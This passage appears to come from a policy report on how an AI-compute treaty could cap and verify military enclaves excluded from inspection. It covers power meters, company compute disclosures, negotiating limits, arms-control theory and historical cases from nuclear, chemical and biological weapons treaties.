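With a separate meter, the parties would not have to rely on the AI chip's own security. They could vet a simple, open meter design as they would an information barrier, and add the meters to existing chips.

An outside meter can measure the number of operations only indirectly, through signals such as electrical current, temperature or network traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into the chip. Comparing this current with a reference recording of the declared work can distinguish training from ordinary use of a model, but the check fails if the reference is corrupt. In an enclave, the host would have to supply the reference and would have a reason to corrupt it.

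Outside meters are also less precise. If current readings gave an enclave's annual total to within 20 percent, a reading of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP would be uncertain by about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a training run at the MIRI draft's limit. Baker and colleagues think keeping errors small may require a sensor for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

The meters' detailed readings would be valuable to a rival, so the meters should have no outside connection and should pass their readings only to the adding computer. The commitments would work the same way, with the meters signing instead of the chips.

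### Company compute accounts

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed compute logs for AI companies that would be the basis for regular public reports, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Perhaps every two weeks, a company would publish the shares of its compute that went to making AI more capable, went to other work or stood idle. An outside auditor would verify the figures. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work that supposedly does not improve capabilities.

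These chips are meant to let a company prove that it has slowed down. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

Dean and Larsen estimate an error of about 6 percent under significant adversarial pressure, for a system that companies have yet to build. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the amount that could be hidden grows with the number of chips. A company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 60,000, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about four days. An enclave with 1,000 could hide the work of 60, which would need more than ten years to reach the same total. A 6 percent error would therefore be acceptable in an enclave if its host allowed the same audit.

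A military would not share its logs with foreign inspectors, because they show what each job was for. Dean and Larsen also want false disclosures to carry legal liability, so that directors and chief executives check the figures for their own protection. But a government that had decided to break a treaty would not prosecute its own officers for helping. Cleared national auditors could keep similar accounts inside the enclave, which might stop a commander from starting a forbidden project without permission, but would give a foreign government little assurance against a violation ordered by the country's leaders. The 6 percent estimate therefore does not apply to a closed military site.

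Enclaves also create a gap in the company accounts. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI research fails if a developer can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors effectively. A company with a defense contract could keep experiments out of its disclosures by moving them to an enclave. A trustworthy total of the enclave's compute would limit how much the company could leave out. The 4 million hours in the example clause are less than 0.05 percent of what a million H100-equivalents can run in a year.

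## How far an exclusion can be narrowed before states refuse

Each bound on an exclusion reduces the host's secrecy, so negotiators have to set a cap high enough that the host will still join and low enough that its rival believes the excluded compute could not break the treaty. A deal is possible only if the smallest amount the host would accept is no larger than the largest amount its rival would accept.

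Because each country is both a host and a rival, an equal cap has to meet both countries' lower limits without exceeding either one's upper limit. Neither government is likely to state its limits honestly, since each gains from exaggerating how much compute its own forces need and how dangerous the other's compute is.

### A numerical example

A military that wanted to run 10,000 copies of a large model at once during a crisis would need about 2,250 H100-equivalents under the earlier assumptions. A reserve for breakdowns and other work raises the lower limit to 3,000.

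The rival wants any forbidden training run in the enclave to last longer than the rival needs to notice it and respond. Its upper limit is

threshold ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days to notice and respond) − extra chips that monitoring could miss

At 50 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day. With a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 400 days to notice and respond, the first part of the formula gives about 5,800 chips. If the rival fears that the enclave could hold another 4,000 undeclared chips, it will accept a cap of 1,800. The host needs more than that, so the two states cannot agree.

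Better monitoring raises the upper limit in two ways, as these illustrative figures show:

| Monitoring | Days to notice and respond | Extra chips it could miss | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence reports | 400 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Gate checks, a power limit and visits added | 400 | 500 | 5,300 |
| An information barrier added | 200 | 500 | 11,100 |

Gate checks and visits make it harder to hide chips, which is enough to allow a deal at any cap between 3,000 and 5,300. They don't show what the chips are computing, so they wouldn't help the rival notice a forbidden run sooner. An information barrier that checked samples of the work could help the rival notice one earlier.

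Algorithmic progress lowers the upper limit again. Suppose the parties cut the threshold to a third each year, to keep up with the slower of the two rates used earlier. The host's needs also fall, but more slowly if commanders keep asking for better models. If the lower limit halves each year, even the strongest monitoring in the table supports a deal for only two years:

| Years from now | Lower limit | Upper limit | Is a deal possible? |
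|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 11,100 | Yes |
| 1 | 1,500 | 3,400 | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | 790 | Barely |
| 3 | 375 | None | No |

By the third year, the 500 chips that monitoring could miss would be enough to complete a forbidden run on their own. If the compute needed for such a run fell sixfold each year, the upper limit would drop below the lower one within the first year. To last, an agreement would need monitoring that keeps improving, or military demand that falls as fast as the threshold.

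The formula leaves out chips hidden elsewhere in the country. Plan A estimates that China might have 42,000 uninspected chips. If a rival added these to the formula, the upper limit would fall below zero, and the rival would have to reject the agreement even if no chips were excluded from inspection. A rival that had already accepted the risk of hidden chips would care mainly about how much the exclusion added to that risk.

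A chip count also leaves out the value of secrecy. A military might prefer 3,000 unmonitored chips to 11,100 monitored ones. The host could therefore refuse the same monitoring that would persuade its rival to accept a larger exclusion.

### Coe and Vaynman's explanation for failed arms control

Arms races cost both sides money, so rivals should often gain by agreeing to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom reach such agreements because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

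Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In slightly simplified form, the first state keeps its promise only if

(*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. The cheater risks losing the share of *S* it receives as a reward. *G* is the gain from having the new weapon, compared with being caught, and *c* is the cost of the effort.

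With *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *c* = 1, monitoring has to detect at least 11 percent of unfinished efforts if a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, and at least 38 percent if the chance is 20 percent. A state that can produce a forbidden model quickly therefore needs closer monitoring.

This transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness. The model's security requirement sets a maximum, because inspections must not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The two limits on excluded compute have the same structure, but are measured in chips.

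Some activities require more openness to verify than others, and some sites can safely allow less of it. Coe and Vaynman expect this conflict between openness and secrecy to be worst where the equipment under limits is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian equipment and close to other secrets. An enclave has most of these features and a large commercial data center away from any base has fewer, which is one reason to keep the exclusion small and physically separate.

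### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programs and also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow the government, so he had reason to fear the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

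Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so the limits didn't require inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because civilian factories could switch to military production. Britain refused inspections. Its Admiralty warned that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

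In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of missile and bomber numbers that would have required inspections. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, so the two countries limited those in the SALT I agreement and left the missiles themselves uncounted. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix explains this change. For an enclave, a similar choice would be to limit the power supply instead of the number of training runs, because a sealed breaker can enforce a power limit from outside.

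A change in procedure can also save a deal, as it did with the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. The United States then settled for the approach that became gate monitoring at Votkinsk, which both governments considered much safer.

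Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The conflict between openness and security did not necessarily cause all of that spending. They chose the cases themselves, and Soviet internal records are scarce, but the British and American documents show officials weighing this conflict.

### Replies to the theory

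The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Skeptics doubt that governments are so eager for a deal. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, questions where the momentum for negotiations would come from, even before states have to weigh inspections against security. Past false alarms about nuclear attack did not obviously make governments more open to arms control.

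Domestic politics is the usual alternative explanation for why states refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves argue about verification only because close inspections are dangerous. Without that danger, a government could accept whatever level of monitoring satisfied its hawks.

In the later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, counting about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and arguing that political upheaval can help produce them. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. If a change of leaders makes it less sure, it may risk an agreement if it gets strict monitoring. The chance for a narrow AI exclusion might therefore come during political change and doubt rather than after years of growing trust.

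The theory also fits AI less well than missiles because it treats arming as a pure cost, so both sides save money by stopping. Training a large AI model can earn money and help science, and states that ban it give up those benefits. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover costly restrictions on civilian activity. Even perfect monitoring might therefore fail to produce an AI agreement.

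### Daley's feedback loop and Panda's case against worst-case thinking

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each country would have warning of the other's runs and remain free to continue its own. Such an agreement could probably allow a larger exclusion than a ban could, because an undeclared run would be an unwelcome surprise but would not produce a forbidden model.

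Better monitoring technology may help less than expected, because the AI tools that detect a hidden run can also extract secrets from data that seems harmless. Monthly compute totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when analysts combine them with satellite images and hiring records. The host must also consider what future tools could extract from data its rival stores today.

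Daley describes the result as a loop. Fear of spying makes the host release less data, which leaves the rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. In the numerical example, each turn of the loop would raise the host's lower limit or reduce the rival's upper limit.

One remedy, which Daley calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Information barriers and range proofs are attempts at this, but Daley calls it conjecture that any system could achieve it against a hostile state. Daley also suggests testing possible ways to cheat under rules agreed in advance, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new ones whenever a deal is close. Scientists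 spent two decades on similar joint tests for the nuclear test ban, which is much too long for AI.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues from experience with nuclear weapons that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has, and that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. It accepts that governments find such thinking harder to avoid as the possible consequences grow.

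In the numerical example, a rival that expects gate checks and visits to miss 500 chips can accept a cap of 5,300. If it still plans for 4,000 missed chips with the same checks, the highest cap it can accept falls back to 1,800 and the deal fails. Coe and Vaynman's model supports Panda on this point because, in it, monitoring can deter cheating without being perfect.

But some treaties can tolerate more uncertainty than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because one extra weapon matters less when the state already has a hundred. A ban on very capable AI models is more like the limit of zero. A single forbidden model could be decisive, and its owner could copy it. So a rival would have good reason to ask for more certainty than it would about a hundred-and-first warhead, though not complete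 certainty.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year. The Americans, who had once asked for as many as 20, refused to accept fewer than seven.

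The Soviet government feared espionage. A secret paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that year, which Coe and Vaynman cite, concluded that Moscow's main worry was that inspectors traveling through Soviet territory might identify targets for an American attack. Soviet leaders also disliked having foreigners they did not control on their soil.

American officials worried more about missing a secret test. One way to hide a test was to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves. The method was real, but Daley notes its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Neither of the proposed quotas, three or seven inspections a year, came directly from the science.

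In August 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the other's tests without inspectors. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years. Negotiators who cannot agree on access to enclaves could likewise exclude all military compute, which would allow an agreement to be signed but leave its largest gap open.

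### US exclusions from nuclear and chemical inspections

The United States signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. Unlike the standard text, it excludes agency access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to associated places and information. The United States wanted the exclusion to protect its nuclear weapons program and other defense work, and it decides for itself when the exclusion applies.

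Other countries could accept this because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so an American weapons laboratory that kept inspectors out was not hiding a forbidden activity. An AI enclave is different because a training limit would apply inside it too. The protocol is therefore a precedent for what a powerful state may demand, but a weak argument for granting an unlimited exclusion in an AI treaty.

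The chemical case comes closer to outright refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let members refuse a challenge inspection. Yet section 307 of the 1998 US law that implements it lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. Another section forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

Congress was responding to an old worry. When the United States proposed very open chemical weapons inspections in 1984, the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported access to all military and government sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite. They did not want a foreign government to gain entry to an unrelated secret site just by filing a complaint, and they opposed offering terms that the United States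 itself could not accept. American negotiators sometimes made such offers anyway, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame, so a state's public offers are poor evidence of what it would accept.

No member has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested how other governments would respond if a president used section 307. An adversary of the United States could pass a similar law and cite section 307 as precedent. An AI agreement could require each state to show, before the limits take effect, that its domestic law permits the agreed visits.

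### The rejection of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that further changes would not make it acceptable.

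The US government objected mainly that the inspections would not catch a determined cheater and would put biodefense work and company secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, effective inspection required more openness than Washington could tolerate. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so a brief visit proves little, but it may expose valuable processes in the surrounding plant.

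Secrecy about biodefense mattered throughout the 1990s. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons program cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States gave up a chance to inspect Russian biodefense sites mainly to protect its own. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed secret American projects, including work on a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which inspectors might have mistaken for weapons development. Daley says negotiators also fought about export controls, so the conflict between openness and secrecy was not the only reason the talks failed.

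The biological case should worry the designers of an AI agreement most, because inspecting AI chips, like inspecting fermenters, reveals little about what their owner does with them. But the chips' power supply and manufacture are easier to monitor, so an agreement has a better chance if inspectors mainly check those and do not have to judge the purpose of secret work.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, found that verification in other weapons treaties often, though not always, becomes stricter as weapons become more dangerous. It describes lighter verification as the most feasible for AI, with several compliance mechanisms but less intrusive inspections.

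### American and Chinese positions in 2026

Neither government has offered to open its military compute to the other. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. A government with that view would accept only a large exclusion, because it expects military AI to grow quickly.

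China has been more willing to endorse rules in principle. In a 2021 position paper to a UN weapons meeting, it called for human control of AI weapons and opposed using AI to seek absolute military advantage, but it did not propose inspections. China has long resisted detailed disclosure of its nuclear forces, arguing that openness harms the weaker side. The same argument would apply to a country with fewer AI chips, because an accurate count would show its rival how far behind it was.

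In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment requires no access to data centers, and nobody can verify it. Talks between the United States and China in 2026 have produced no published agreement to limit or inspect military compute.

In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. The United States and China did not, even though the declaration is not binding and encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI only where this is consistent with national security.

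Conditions for arms control are poor. New START has no successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than other AI or nuclear agreements. Perry World House, which is part of the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that both China and the United States might accept. Promises about nuclear command would not limit the size of enclaves, but they could give the two governments some practice negotiating about military AI.

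### The argument that AI does not suit counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement. Their paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank skeptical of arms control. They expect China to cheat while American courts and companies obey the rules, and they think Beijing favors limits because it is behind.

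Dodge and Hochberg also call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that a treaty can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section with this argument. Instead of a cap, they would deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to China and its allies, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on key supplies could last five to ten years.

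The example of the legal brief is a good objection to a treaty that bans particular uses. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* similarly notes that arms control was built on physical measurements and has no method for confirming how a model will behave. A cap on excluded compute avoids this problem because it limits hardware whatever its use. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the supplies they want to control. If export officials can count chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors with access to data centers should be able to count them too.

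Their objection about trust is harder to answer. They cite smuggling and access through foreign cloud services as evidence that current controls can be evaded. Such evasion would weaken their own policy as well as a treaty, but a treaty would also bind the United States. An American government that expected China to exceed its cap secretly would set its upper limit for China near zero.

### Critics and defenders of Plan A

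The Plan A agreement would require far more openness than any treaty described here, and critics have objected more to its political assumptions than to its calculations. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the United States and China could both fear AI and still disagree over who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Verification cannot produce an agreement if no terms are acceptable to both countries.

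Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. The United States would need sudden control over private laboratories, and China would need to accept independent audits and disclose military-linked work truthfully. Friedman reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, argues that Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centers but has no agreed procedure for deciding which kinds of training to forbid. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critique adds that China may see no need for such an invasive deal if it is only about eight months behind, and warns that a system with physical access to nearly all AI use would make mass surveillance easy.

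One of Plan A's authors replied that a loose arrangement would still be better than none, and invited critics to propose a better one. The author added that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up. On surveillance, the author argued that the alternatives would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did.

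The reply about China is reasonable, but a change in who is ahead would also change both countries' limits. The country that fell behind might demand a larger exclusion to hide its weakness, as Britain did with its stocks in the 1930s. A dispute procedure is also essential for enclaves because evidence would often be incomplete. An eight-chip discrepancy should lead to a recount and a deadline for an explanation, long before anyone considers destroying a data center.

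Friedman would start smaller than Plan A, with notifications, restricted visits to declared civilian clusters and concessions that either side could reverse. This seems easier for states to accept, and it would let inspectors practice before approaching a military site. But it would leave military compute unlimited at first, so it could support a warning agreement much better than a ban.

### Comparing ways to bound an exclusion

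Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. Harack and colleagues are more cautious about armed forces, and expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

The measures that could best protect military secrets while revealing the most about compliance are the least developed. A first agreement would probably have to rely on older methods, which prove less but which governments have already accepted in some form for missiles, chemicals or uranium. In the table below, "high" readiness means states or industry have used the method for years, "medium" means it needs adapting to chips, and "low" means important parts do not yet exist.

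| Measure | What it proves | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared national cap | Nothing alone, but it gives inspectors a number to check | Low: total compute and the location of enclaves | High: the chemical convention has had a national limit since 1997 |
| Accounting for transfers | Strong for chips from inspected sites, nothing for chips that were never registered | Low: chip types, numbers and replacement rates | Medium: nuclear inspectors use similar accounts, but electronic identity checks need work |
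| Gate checks | Moderate: no large unrecorded deliveries | Low to medium: traffic and the contents of some crates | Medium: they worked for missiles, but servers are much smaller |
| Sealed limit on power | Moderate: a maximum number of chips running at once | Very low if nobody takes readings | High: the equipment is ordinary, though the limit needs regular cuts |
| Frequent power readings | Moderate: a maximum amount of computing over time | High: the timing of exercises and operations | High for the meters, low for identifying the type of work |
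| Restricted visits | Strong for the number of servers in the rooms visited, nothing about their work | Medium: layout, staffing and hardware | Medium: treaties have detailed rules, but none for AI enclaves |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Moderate: a large training run would take much longer | Low to medium: wiring and network design | Medium: the hardware exists, but new training methods weaken the limit |
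| Information barrier for training | Potentially strong: no recorded run passed the threshold | Low if it works, very high if it leaks code or model weights | Low: researchers have tested parts but no complete system |
| Chips that report only totals | Potentially strong: the total compute of all registered chips | Low if it works, high if the chip has a back door | Low: no chip on sale has a counter that a rival could trust |
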